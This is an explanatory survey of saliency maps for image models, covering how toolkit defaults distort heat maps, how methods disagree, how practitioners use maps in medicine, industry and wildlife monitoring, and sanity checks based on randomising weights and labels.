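Captum, a toolkit from Meta, adds up each pixel's scores for red, green and blue, then by default drops the sign of the total. A pixel with +5 for red and −5 for blue therefore gets a zero and disappears. Simonyan and colleagues' rule, which takes the largest score regardless of sign, would give it 5. Google's commercial service shows only positive scores unless the user changes the setting. Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* recommends looking at the negative ones when debugging a model.

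The scaling step in pytorch-grad-cam, which appears in a copy of its code on Hugging Face, subtracts each map's lowest score and then divides by the highest remaining value. It does this separately for every image. Here is the effect on two photographs:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A, raw scores | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Photograph B, raw scores | 0 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
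| Either photograph, scaled to its own maximum | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both heat maps get an equally red spot in region 4, although the scores in B are a thousand times smaller. Red means only "the highest score in this picture", so viewers cannot compare two such heat maps by colour. Even when every score is close to zero, the map has a red spot. If the engineer divided both sets of scores by 10, B would be blue all over.

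Captum also scales each map by its own values. It warns only when the number it divides by is below 0.00001 that the picture may be misleading, so photograph B would not trigger the warning. Captum leaves out the colour bar by default, and switching it on would not help here, because the bar shows the scaled values rather than the raw ones.

A shared scale solves the problem for maps from the same model, method and layer, but not for maps from different methods, because their scores measure different things.

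### Thresholds and smoothing

Engineers often hide low scores to make a heat map easier to read. Google Cloud's sample settings for integrated gradients exclude every pixel below the 70th percentile. A percentile threshold always leaves roughly the same share of the picture highlighted, about 30% here, whether the model relied on one small patch or on the whole scene. A viewer might think the size of the highlighted area shows how much of the picture the model used, when the engineer's setting determined it.

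Captum's default filter instead takes the highest-scoring pixels that together make up 2% of the total score and gives them all the top colour. This stops a few extreme scores from leaving the other pixels too pale to see, but the viewer can no longer tell which of the top pixels scored highest.

pytorch-grad-cam also offers two kinds of smoothing, under the heading "Smoothing to get nice looking CAMs". One averages the maps from mirrored, brightened and darkened copies of the image, which takes six times as long and, according to the developers, centres the map better on the object. The other keeps only the main pattern in the weighted feature maps, which removes much of the noise. Both may remove real artefacts. But if the model relied on the ice beside the seal, a setting that moves the colour onto the seal makes the map more plausible and less faithful.

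### Colours and overlay

By default, pytorch-grad-cam uses a rainbow scale called jet, which runs from blue for low scores to red for high ones. The sample code in *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) uses the same scale in reverse. In the paper's demonstration, the evidence for "German shepherd" is blue and the evidence against it, from a cat's face in the same photograph, is red. Someone used to Grad-CAM pictures would read this one backwards. MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging, rescales its maps so that the highest score becomes 0 and the lowest becomes 1. Applying the ordinary jet scale to those numbers would colour the most important region blue.

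Another fault of jet is that yellow, in the upper middle of the scale, looks brighter than the red at the top. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of whether a feature's on-screen brightness matches its importance, and jet would do badly on it.

A two-colour scale can show both signs, usually with blue for negative, white for zero and red for positive, but only if white stays at zero. If the software stretches the scale to fit the four scores in the first table, from −6 to 8, white falls at the midpoint, 1, and a region that scored zero comes out faintly blue, as though it counted against the class. *Visualizing Results*, part of the documentation for another toolkit, Zennit, draws one set of numbers in eight ways by varying the sign, the scaling and the colours.

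The last step is to combine the colours with the photograph. A later copy of pytorch-grad-cam's code on Hugging Face gives the photograph a weight of one half by default. Captum shows the map alone unless the user asks for an overlay, when it turns the photograph grey and lays the map over it at 50% opacity. Hu and colleagues' sample code uses 30%. The blended colour depends partly on the photograph, so the same score looks darker over black ice than over snow. The object's outline also shows through the colours, so a viewer may think the map is more precise than it is.

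### When methods disagree

Two methods can produce different heat maps for the same decision, even with identical display settings. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They generally considered methods to disagree when they picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all ignored differences in raw values, which they considered impossible to compare across methods.

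Krishna and colleagues also measured disagreement between explanation methods on 1,449 photographs, using ResNet-18. They compared how the methods ranked the parts of each image by importance, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. The correlation was about 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that hide regions of the image, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

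This contrast is less clear than it looks, because LIME and KernelSHAP are close relatives and ranked a limited number of regions that people had outlined in advance, whereas the gradient methods ranked every pixel. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also measure different things: integrated gradients measures contribution, and SmoothGrad measures sensitivity. Krishna and colleagues' tests on tables of data about criminal defendants fit this explanation, since the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Some disagreement therefore comes from measuring different things and does not prove that either method is wrong. But a viewer who sees only a heat map cannot tell which of the two it shows.

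The choice of method also matters in cancer pathology. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, da Silva (2026) tested five kinds of map on three networks that detect breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. After converting each map to a highlighted area, da Silva measured the overlap between pairs of methods with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. Two maps that each highlighted a random half of the patch would score about 0.5, so how much agreement these averages show depends on how much of the patch the maps cover.

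No method did best at everything. Maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each cell separately, matched the pathologists' markings most closely, while SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best in removal tests. SHAP took 14.2 seconds per patch and Grad-CAM++ took 0.06. A slide can contain 10,000 patches, which would take SHAP about 39 hours and Grad-CAM++ 10 minutes, so SHAP may be too slow for a busy laboratory.

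da Silva proposes showing pathologists the areas that at least two of three methods highlight. This would filter out some quirks of individual methods, but methods can share a mistake, and agreement between them does not measure faithfulness. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) goes further and trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree more. Agreement that an engineer has trained into a model is weaker evidence than agreement that arises on its own.

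### How people choose, and how they might

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for a model that predicts the risk of reoffending. Each pair came from the case on which the two methods agreed best, yet in 68% of answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When participants explained which one they would rely on, about a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition favor plausible explanations, so they would tend to discard a map that revealed a shortcut.

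Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm or good software documentation, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The sample is small and the test used tabular data, but Boggust and colleagues found much the same when they interviewed nine people. All eight who had used saliency methods chose them partly for their popularity.

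Boggust and colleagues propose a standard document for each method, called a saliency card. It covers ten attributes in three groups:

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| How the method works | Whether it gives the same map every time; how much depends on the user's settings; how much access to the model it needs; how much computing it takes; how easy it is to say what a score means |
| What changes the map | Changes to the image; changes to the class explained; changes to the model |
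| What a viewer sees | Whether it highlights only what is needed; whether the visible pattern matches the scores |

The interviews suggest why a single ranking of methods would not work. A radiologist wanted a method that gives the same map every time, because a small shift on an X-ray could change a diagnosis. A developer who looks for shortcuts was interested in methods whose maps vary from run to run, since each run might reveal other features the model could rely on. The radiologist also worried that a software vendor might leave important settings at their defaults, such as a black baseline on X-rays, where black can carry meaning.

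With the cards, users could pick a method suited to their priorities in a few minutes. This suggests the cards are easy to use, but Boggust and colleagues did not test whether the chosen methods gave more faithful maps. A card also describes a method in general, so an engineer can learn from it that a method tends to ignore changes to the model, but not whether a particular heat map of a particular seal is faithful.

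### What blurring does to a map

Changes to the photograph can change the map even when every setting stays the same. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) blurred a photograph of a man with a fish and computed Grad-CAM maps for "fish". With light blur, the model's confidence stayed at 0.988, and the map had a correlation of 0.814 with the one for the sharp photograph. With heavier blur, the confidence fell to 0.390 and the correlation to −0.314, and the highlight moved from the fish to the man. At the heaviest level, the model's top answer was "dog", so a toolkit that explains the top class by default would have produced a map for "dog" instead of "fish".

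Further training on blurred images made the model more accurate, but its maps remained distorted. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a new network, penalising it for wrong answers and for Grad-CAM maps that differed from the original model's map of the sharp photograph. They also trained it to estimate how blurred the image is. They report more accurate predictions and maps closer to the sharp-image ones, for changes in colour and daylight as well as blur. People who used the maps found them more truthful and helpful.

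Zhang and colleagues call the new maps more faithful, meaning faithful to the original scene. They acknowledge that the distorted map shows which parts of the blurred image are important to the network's output, so it may be the more faithful one for checking the model. The new training may change what the network uses as well as how its map looks, but a close match to the original map cannot establish this. Judging the new map by that match also assumes that the original map was correct.

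### Whoever presents the map also chose it

With five methods, three layers, two ways to treat the sign, three thresholds and smoothing either on or off, an engineer can make 180 heat maps of one decision. The engineer may try several in good faith and keep the one that looks most sensible, but this selects for plausibility, and the park manager sees only the chosen map. People can also manipulate saliency maps deliberately.

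When an ecologist uses a heat map to defend a count, the map therefore partly reflects the ecologist's own choices. It is stronger evidence if the ecologist fixed the settings before seeing the disputed photograph and used the same ones for every other photograph. The manager also needs to know the method, layer, class, treatment of positive and negative scores, threshold and range of raw scores, and whether other reasonable settings moved the warm colours off the black ice.

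## How practitioners use saliency maps in deployed systems

In the organisations that first used explanations, most of the people who looked at them were engineers. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations for their 2020 paper. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools and described what they hoped to get from them. The other 30 or so described how their organisations already used them.

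In this second group, the most common technique was feature importance, which scores each input by how much it affected the output. A saliency map does this for an image, but most of the deployed examples involved tables or text. Of the eight examples that the paper lists, six use feature importance and two involve images. Engineers receive the explanation in five of the eight, and loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators in the rest. None of the explanations go to a borrower, a driver or anyone else affected by the model's output.

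Organisations held explanations back partly because they judged them against the views of domain experts, and the two often differed. Some had an expert check each explanation before a user saw it, which filters for plausibility. When an explanation differs from an expert's view, the explanation may be wrong, or it may correctly describe a model that has learned an unsound pattern. An organisation that withholds the odd-looking explanations won't find out which. The engineers made better use of these disagreements by treating them as a sign that something needed investigating.

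The sample is not representative. Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, and around half were academic or non-profit.

### Smiles, cheeks and 100 million frames

One of the two image examples comes from a firm that analyses video of drivers' faces. Its engineers used variants of the gradient methods to compute heat maps for a smile detector, and expected the maps to highlight the mouth. This worked well on very small sets of video, where the engineers could see which scenes produced false alarms and why, and whether correct detections relied on the right part of the face. The firm did not show the maps to drivers.

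The maps also revealed a problem with the firm's cheek-raise detector. The firm had trained it on the same data as the smile detector, with different labels, but its heat maps still centred on the mouth. People usually raise their cheeks when they smile, but they also do so when squinting into the sun, and a detector that relies on the mouth could easily miss that. The firm accepted the smile detector's use of the mouth but not the cheek-raise detector's, and heat maps could not have determined which use was acceptable. The firm's vice president of AI told Bhatt and colleagues that engineers have to know how far they want a model to exploit correlated features.

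The paper mentions no follow-up test, such as covering the mouth to see whether the cheek-raise score fell, so the only evidence it gives for this shortcut is the heat maps. To address the problem, the firm built separate models for signs such as closed eyes and yawns, then fitted a simple model that combines the signs into a judgement of drowsiness. Engineers can see which signs contributed to that judgement, but each of the separate models is as opaque as the original.

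The method became impractical when the firm tried to use it at full scale. The firm had 100 million frames, and viewing each heat map for one second would take a person more than three years of nonstop work. Averaging the maps produces mostly a blur, because the same pixel position may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next, whereas averaging works for tables of data because a column such as "age" means the same thing for every loan applicant. The vice president thought the averaged map contained little information. The firm considered grouping similar maps by computer, but people would still have had to look at each group and name what its maps highlighted.

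Averaging saliency maps across images would clearly show a shortcut that stays in one place, like the white square in the corner of Birchfield's automobile pictures. For features that move from image to image, an engineer can first reduce each map to a single number, such as the share of the score that falls inside a box around the mouth, and then average the numbers. A person or another model has to supply the boxes.

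The other image example is a firm that screens uploaded pictures for adult and violent content. Its quality team's main measure is the size of the smallest change that gets a picture past the detector, not a heat map. To search for this change, the team repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the detector's error. It calculates the size of the change as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, and averages this over randomly chosen test pictures. A higher average means that an attacker has to alter pictures more to get them past the detector.

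The firm noticed that its more robust models also had more convincing gradient maps, which highlighted the relevant parts of the picture. Robust models may rely more on the offending content. Their gradients could also just be less noisy, which would make the maps look better whatever the models relied on.

### What has changed since

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of studies, finds that practitioners have been using explanation toolkits in their daily operations since 2023. They also increasingly customise the output of LIME and SHAP to highlight what matters most to their stakeholders. This probably makes explanations easier to use, but it also gives whoever customises them another chance to shift the emphasis towards what the audience expects.

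The ways developers check their models seem to have changed less. *iNNspector* (2024), a paper about a debugging tool, describes interviews with developers of deep learning models. Only one debugged his models systematically, and he did so only "occasionally". The others used trial and error, switched to a different network design, or sometimes looked at explanations of individual examples.

Practitioners have also continued to complain about unstable explanations. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, one of whom called LIME "highly volatile" because each run gave very different results. Experts interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) still reported results they could not reproduce, which is a problem for anyone who has to certify a system.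 They knew about the criticisms of SHAP but said it was popular because it is free and easy to use.

Some people avoid the problem by using models simple enough to understand directly. *Position* (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, of whom 18 used such models and nine used nothing else. Only about a fifth of the respondents worked in industry, so the survey is a poor guide to deployed systems. Such models are also rarely an option for photographs.

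*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 14 doctors who also did research and 12 policy researchers, all of whom regularly used explanations. Of the 26 interviewees, 12 had used gradient methods such as Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, and 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME. None understood the inner workings of any other method, including the gradient methods.

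Most interviewees were aware of the risk. Twenty-four disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was, and one said, "I constantly struggle with worrying about using an incorrect explanation". Nearly all wanted to question the model in ordinary language, as they would a colleague, and Lakkaraju et al. propose building systems that allow this.

Letting users converse with the system would help with some of the problems in the previous section, since they could ask which class a map explains or request the map for another class. It would not make the map more faithful, and a fluent answer based on a bad map could be worse than the map alone. Twenty-four interviewees also wanted the system to show how accurate its explanations are, which is harder to build.

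### Poor-quality electrocardiograms in Brazil

Portal Telemedicina, a Brazilian telemedicine company, planned to show heat maps to people with no training in AI. Its technicians record electrocardiograms and send images of them to doctors elsewhere. About 7.5% of the company's medical exams are of poor quality, and by the time a doctor notices, the patient may have begun a long journey home. The company therefore trained a network to flag bad recordings while the patient is still in the clinic.

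For *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms*, Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) interviewed two executives, three developers and four technicians at the company. They showed each person a bad recording with a heat map, a corrected version of the same recording, and a model card (a short document on a model's purpose, data and limits). All nine found the heat map useful, and almost all thought it was the best choice for technicians. The interviewees preferred the corrected recording for training and the model card for executives and doctors.

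This is evidence of what people liked when they saw an example, not evidence that it helps them. A technician needs to know what to fix, such as a misplaced electrode, a frayed wire or a patient who keeps moving. The heat map shows where on the trace the trouble lies, but the technician has to work out the cause.

The model's errors also limit how much any explanation could help. With realistic proportions of good and bad recordings, the model found 42% of the bad ones, and 68% of its flags were correct. If 75 recordings in every 1,000 are bad, it would catch about 32, miss about 43 and wrongly flag about 15 good ones. A heat map that appears with a flag would not help technicians find the 43 bad recordings the model missed, and a convincing heat map on one of the 15 wrongly flagged recordings might lead a technician to repeat a good exam.

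Lucic and colleagues designed a trial that could have measured this. The three conditions were no AI, the model's prediction alone, and the prediction with a Grad-CAM map. Each of six clinics would work under two of them, switching halfway through. Technicians would record whether they agreed with each flag and whether they repeated the exam, and doctors would later judge which exams had needed repeating. The paper presents the trial as a plan, without results, so the case for heat maps at the company rests on the nine interviews.

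### Matching animals at Wild Me

Wild Me, a wildlife conservation non-profit, has used heat maps in a working product for years. Researchers upload a photograph of an animal, such as a sea turtle, to one of its websites, which are called Wildbooks. The software ranks the individual turtles in its database by how closely they match, and the researcher decides whether any of them is the same animal. The researcher can click a button to see heat maps of the uploaded photograph and the possible match, which are meant to show which regions contributed to the match.

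For *Transparency in the Wild* (2024), Turri, Morrison and colleagues spent five months studying how people used the system. They attended the engineers' meetings, read 362 forum posts and interviewed five experienced users. The engineers relied on heat maps to look for blind spots and spurious patterns, and to show them to one another. The product team valued the heat maps as a way to build trust.

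Users got less out of the heat maps. They generally compared the animals' markings by eye, and one user who keeps a catalogue of sharks did not know the heat maps existed. The site deletes the maps a week or two after a match, and some users complained on the forum that they could no longer find them. A researcher who has to defend a population estimate a year later will have the maps only if they saved a copy.

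The users who study snow leopards and sea turtles had both shown heat maps to outsiders, including policymakers, government officials and other researchers, to justify their use of the system and the validity of their results. But the snow leopard researcher told Turri and colleagues that the system sometimes matched patterns that were not the same. A trained user can catch this error by looking at the two photographs side by side and checking whether the highlighted spots correspond. An official who sees one well-chosen example in a presentation cannot tell from it how often the system makes this mistake.

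What the heat maps mean has also been changing. Wild Me's older algorithm, HotSpotter, looks for matching features in two photographs, and its map can show those features directly. The newer one, MiewID, is a deep network that turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares the lists. It has no class score, so engineers have to adapt Grad-CAM++ to it, and the maps can have gridlike patterns that are hard to understand. Turri and colleagues tried a different technique on the same kind of network and also struggled to get reasonable maps.

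A user who learned to trust HotSpotter's heat maps has no good reason to extend that trust to MiewID's, even though the same button displays both.

### Heat maps, boxes and outlines in commercial products

In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), 65% of trainees and 79% of senior radiologists rated heat maps essential. This may be because 96% of the participants explain their own diagnoses to colleagues by pointing to important features of the image. A radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that heat maps increased confidence "because I can see what it saw", which assumes that the map faithfully shows what the model used.

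McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, reviewed products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared to help interpret medical images. By far the most common output was a yes or no, which is simpler than a saliency map. Triage tools, which move urgent scans up the queue, give one answer for the whole scan, and detection tools, which point out suspicious spots, give one for each spot. Where products indicate a location, some use boxes and others use heat maps.

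Radiologists can check a box or an outline against the scan because it marks something in the patient, such as a nodule. They cannot check a saliency map this way, because it describes the model rather than the patient. In its white paper *Explainable AI in radiology*, the Italian Society of Medical and Interventional Radiology suggests that explanation may be a marginal issue for software that outlines organs or detects lesions, because radiologists can correct the output before they sign the report.

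*A trustworthy AI reality-check* reviews 14 certified radiology products on sale in Europe. One of them, AI-RAD Companion Prostate MR from Siemens Healthineers, outlines the prostate, estimates its volume and marks lesions, so the outline is itself part of the product's output. Others, such as Annalise Enterprise CXR, which looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays, and CAD4TB, which looks for signs of tuberculosis, help clinics decide which cases need attention first. A heat map would add more to a verdict on a whole X-ray than to an outline, but a product's stated purpose does not show whether the vendor provides one.

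Not every heat map on a hospital screen is a saliency map. A vendor can train a network on outlined lesions to score how suspicious each region looks, then colour the regions by score. A radiologist can check whether a red region in this kind of map looks like disease, but cannot check whether a red region in a saliency map raised the model's score. The two kinds of map may look identical, so users need the vendor to tell them which one they have.

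Defects are rare in factories, so many inspection systems learn only what good products look like and search for anything unusual. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes the anomaly heat maps that researchers developed for such systems, which need no labelled examples. In many of them, the software scores how far each region departs from normal and derives its overall verdict from those scores. The map is then part of the calculation, whereas Grad-CAM estimates afterwards what a classifier relied on.

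A saliency map can fail to show what a network responds to. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on networks that classify patterns of defects on silicon wafers. One network was right about 95% to 96% of the time, but its Grad-CAM map was nearly the same for every wafer. To do so well, the network must have responded to differences between wafers that the map didn't show. Laying the heat map over a picture of the wafer, as inspectors would normally see it, made this problem with the map harder to spot.

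This was a research experiment, and it is hard to say how many inspection systems on the market use either kind of map. Factory software generally does not need the kind of clearance that medical devices do, so there is no public register to count from.

### The Glacier Bay seal detector

The harbour seal project gives the fullest public account of heat maps in an ecological model. Zhou and colleagues started with 1,974 drone images from Glacier Bay, kept back 76 for testing, and trained a Faster R-CNN, a common type of detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. On the test images, the detector's mean average precision was 0.98 out of 1. This score is highest when a detector finds every seal without false alarms, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

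That figure may overstate the detector's performance. Consecutive photographs in the 2023 and 2024 surveys overlapped by 65% to 70%, and the paper does not report whether the researchers kept overlapping photographs together when they divided the data. If they did not, some seals in the test images may also have appeared in the training images.

Zhou and colleagues then measured how well three kinds of map agreed with the boxes that people had drawn around the seals:

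| Method | Share of highlighted pixels inside the boxes | Boxes that contained the highest-scoring pixel |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 68% | 125 of 132 (95%) |
| HiResCAM | 59% | 92 of 132 (70%) |
| LIME | 49% | 122 of 132 (92%) |

The shares varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 25 to 31 percentage points. Turning each map into a number that the researchers can average solves the driver-monitoring firm's problem on a small scale. But these numbers measure plausibility, so they are reassuring about the detector only if the maps are faithful.

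The ranking of the methods is also hard to interpret. HiResCAM did worse than LayerCAM, but it subtracts evidence against the class, which LayerCAM discards, so its peak could fall outside a box for legitimate reasons. LIME's hit rate was high partly because the researchers adapted it to give more weight to patches on or near a detected seal and to suppress distant background. An ecologist therefore could not have used these LIME maps to learn whether the detector relied on distant background.

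### What the masking test shows

The next step was to hide parts of the seals. The software divided each image into small patches of similar colour and considered those that touched the detected box, adding a thin ring around it if there were too few. It tried altering each patch, kept the change that lowered the detector's confidence most, and repeated this until the confidence fell below 0.5 or it had made 80 changes. Zhou and colleagues report the results for three kinds of alteration:

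| Alteration | Average fall in confidence | Detections suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with a background colour | 0.97 | 97% |
| Replace with random noise | 0.87 | 80% |
| Blur | 0.27 | 21% |

The test shows that the detector depends on the seal, or at least on what lies in and just around the box. A likely-looking ice floe is not enough to sustain a detection, which rules out the crudest sort of shortcut. The test does not show whether the surroundings also play a part, because the researchers never altered the ice while leaving the seal alone.

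The test provides no evidence about the heat maps, although Zhou and colleagues present it as a check on whether the regions in the maps are necessary. The software chose the patches by searching for those that hurt the detector most, without using the maps, so the figures in this table would be the same even if every LayerCAM map had been wrong. To test the maps, the researchers would have had to hide the pixels that a map scored highest and compare the effect with hiding an equal area chosen at random from the same box. Removal tests of that kind have their own difficulties.

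A blurred seal is still a dark, elongated shape on pale ice, and the detector usually still detected it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on intact body contours and coherent patterns rather than on context, but the blur result would also be expected from a detector that too readily classifies dark, elongated shapes as seals.

A result in an appendix supports the same conclusion. When the researchers filled the patches with black instead of a background colour, they suppressed the detection in 40 of the 76 images. They describe this as a 100% success rate, better than the 97% for the background colour, but the 100% covers only the 40 images where the method worked. If the other 36 were failures, black was a much weaker mask, and the detector still reported a seal in nearly half the images after the software painted parts of the animal black. The researchers interpret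 the result as a sign that colour matters little, but it looks more like a hint that darkness matters quite a lot.

This would fit the detector's false alarms, which included several patches of black ice, four dark shapes at the edges of images and one in open water. Another was a real seal that the annotators had missed. In the black-ice example, anyone would have suspected the ice from the detector's box alone, and the maps mainly added some assurance that nothing outside the box had caused the false alarm.

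Besides adding black ice without seals to the training images, Zhou and colleagues sensibly propose varying the backgrounds more and having people check detections where there is black ice or rock. The paper's description of its data includes a possible cause of the problem that no heat map could have revealed. Before training, the researchers removed photographs without a seal on floating ice, to keep empty scenes from dominating the dataset. This may have removed many of the pictures from which the detector would have learned what black ice looks like. The paper does not report retraining the detector, so nobody yet knows whether the fixes work.

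### Should explanations be routine?

Several of the same researchers have since argued that explanations should be a standard part of validating ecological models. In *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can score well on test images and still depend on a background that will be different at the next site. Test accuracy will not reveal this if the test images come from the same place as the training images, as they often do in ecology.

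The later paper is more careful about heat maps than the earlier one. It warns that a plausible map may not be faithful, and recommends that researchers test explanations as well as look at them. It also recommends looking beyond single images. An ecologist could compare the share of the score inside the boxes for correct detections and false alarms, or for bright and dull days, and investigate if it dropped suddenly in one group. This is probably the paper's most useful proposal, because it is much harder to produce a pattern across hundreds of maps by picking a flattering example.

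The most informative new experiments edit the photographs instead of using saliency maps. Bent and colleagues used an image generator to replace seals with realistic ice or boats, then ran a second detector, a YOLOv9, on the results. Realistic edits avoid one weakness of the earlier masks, since a seal-shaped patch of flat colour is unlike anything in the training data. When they replaced a seal with ice, the detection disappeared. In one photograph with several seals, removing one raised the detector's confidence in its neighbour, which suggests that it does not score each animal independently. The detector produced no detection for one boat that replaced a seal, but labelled another as a seal.

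That last result identifies a specific weakness and the kind of photograph that might correct it. It also comes from changing the image and watching the output, so it does not depend on whether any map is faithful. But the paper gives only individual examples of these edits, without rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the detector confuses a boat with a seal half the time or one time in fifty.

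The paper's second case applies LIME to a model that outlines whales in drone images. The highlights fell mainly on the whales but also on the disturbed water around one of them. Disturbed water is a reasonable clue to a whale, but it is unreliable where boats leave wakes. The model correctly outlined only the whale in a test image that included a boat. This result is encouraging but comes from a single image.

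Bent and colleagues do not compare teams that validated a model with heat maps against teams that spent the same time examining its errors or testing it at a new site, so the case for making explanations routine rests on examples of what they can reveal. In the seal example, the bounding boxes already showed much of what the maps suggested. Maps are more useful when a model gets the right answer for a bad reason, because there is no misplaced box to reveal the problem. An unfaithful map would also do the most harm in those cases.

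## Whether the map depends on what the model learned

A trained network and an untrained network of the same design differ only in their weights. If a saliency method gives the same map for both, the map cannot explain anything the trained network learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two tests, which researchers have used, disputed and revised since.

### Scrambling the weights and shuffling the labels

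In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues computed a map for a photograph, replaced the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and repeated the process until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps with Inception v3, a large image classifier. They also randomized single layers, leaving the others intact, to see which layers each map depended on.

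The label test instead shuffles the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. A new network is trained on these labels until it gives the assigned label for more than 95% of the training pictures. It can do this only by memorising them, and on new pictures it does no better than guessing. Its maps are then compared with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map did not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

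To compare two maps, they computed the rank correlation between their scores, once with the signs and once without. They also used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small patches at the same position in two pictures, and a measure of whether edges run in the same directions. Maps compared with random noise scored close to zero on all of these, so a high value means that some of the original map survived. The results differed sharply between methods:

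| Method | After scrambling the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed substantially | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, into more disconnected patches |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Barely changed | Guided backpropagation changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Kept the object's outline, but with scrambled signs | Kept the outline, but with changed signs |

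Guided backpropagation failed most strikingly on a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its map looked virtually the same after Adebayo and colleagues replaced every weight in the network with a random number. A doctor could have found either map convincing, although the second came from a network that retained nothing from its training.

Some of the passes are less clear. Adebayo and colleagues, who set no numerical pass mark, judged that Grad-CAM passed. Yet its structural similarity stayed about as high as guided backpropagation's, perhaps because coarse maps have large blank areas that match. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, counts SmoothGrad as passing too, but notes that its map of a bird turned into the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

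### Why the outline survives

Guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps most resembled an edge detector's output, also changed least. Adebayo and colleagues use a tiny network to show how outlines can appear without any learning. The network applies one 3 by 3 filter and a ReLU, then adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel gave a positive result. In a patch of clear sky, all nine positions give the same result, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At the edge of a bird, some positions switch on or off and the gradient changes, so the outline appears even with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but do not prove it.

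Integrated gradients and gradient times input have a further reason to keep the outline, because they multiply by the pixel values. Here is a pale bird against a night sky, with made-up numbers:

| | Sky, left | Sky, right | Bird's head | Bird's wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 100 | 80 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Gradient times value, trained network | 0.3 | −0.2 | 40 | 24 |
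| Gradient, scrambled network | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Gradient times value, scrambled network | −0.4 | 0.3 | 50 | −32 |

The bird stands out in both maps because its pixels are bright. The two maps rank the four pixels identically by absolute value, so their rank correlation is 1. The correlation drops to 0.2 when the signs are included, because the wing has a negative value in the scrambled network's map, indicating evidence against the class.

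In the real experiments too, the signed rank correlation for integrated gradients fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, while the unsigned one stayed high. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, replied that integrated gradients passes the weight test if the signs are kept (recounted in Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*). This is a fair defence of the scores, but a weaker one of the heat maps people see. Captum, for example, drops the signs by default, so its users may be looking at the version that fails the test.

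Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that leaving the multiplication out of integrated gradients almost halved the structural similarity between the original and scrambled maps. They recommend computing a map both ways to see how much of it comes from the image. In a text classifier, integrated gradients changed after scrambling even with the multiplication. Words have no outline to preserve, and positive and negative values tend to cancel when the software adds up the many numbers that represent a word.

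Other researchers changed the method to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the outline of a handwritten 3 disappears from the map when the model is trained on shuffled labels. However, adding enough noise to the map would also remove this misleading outline.

### Does guided backpropagation deserve to fail?

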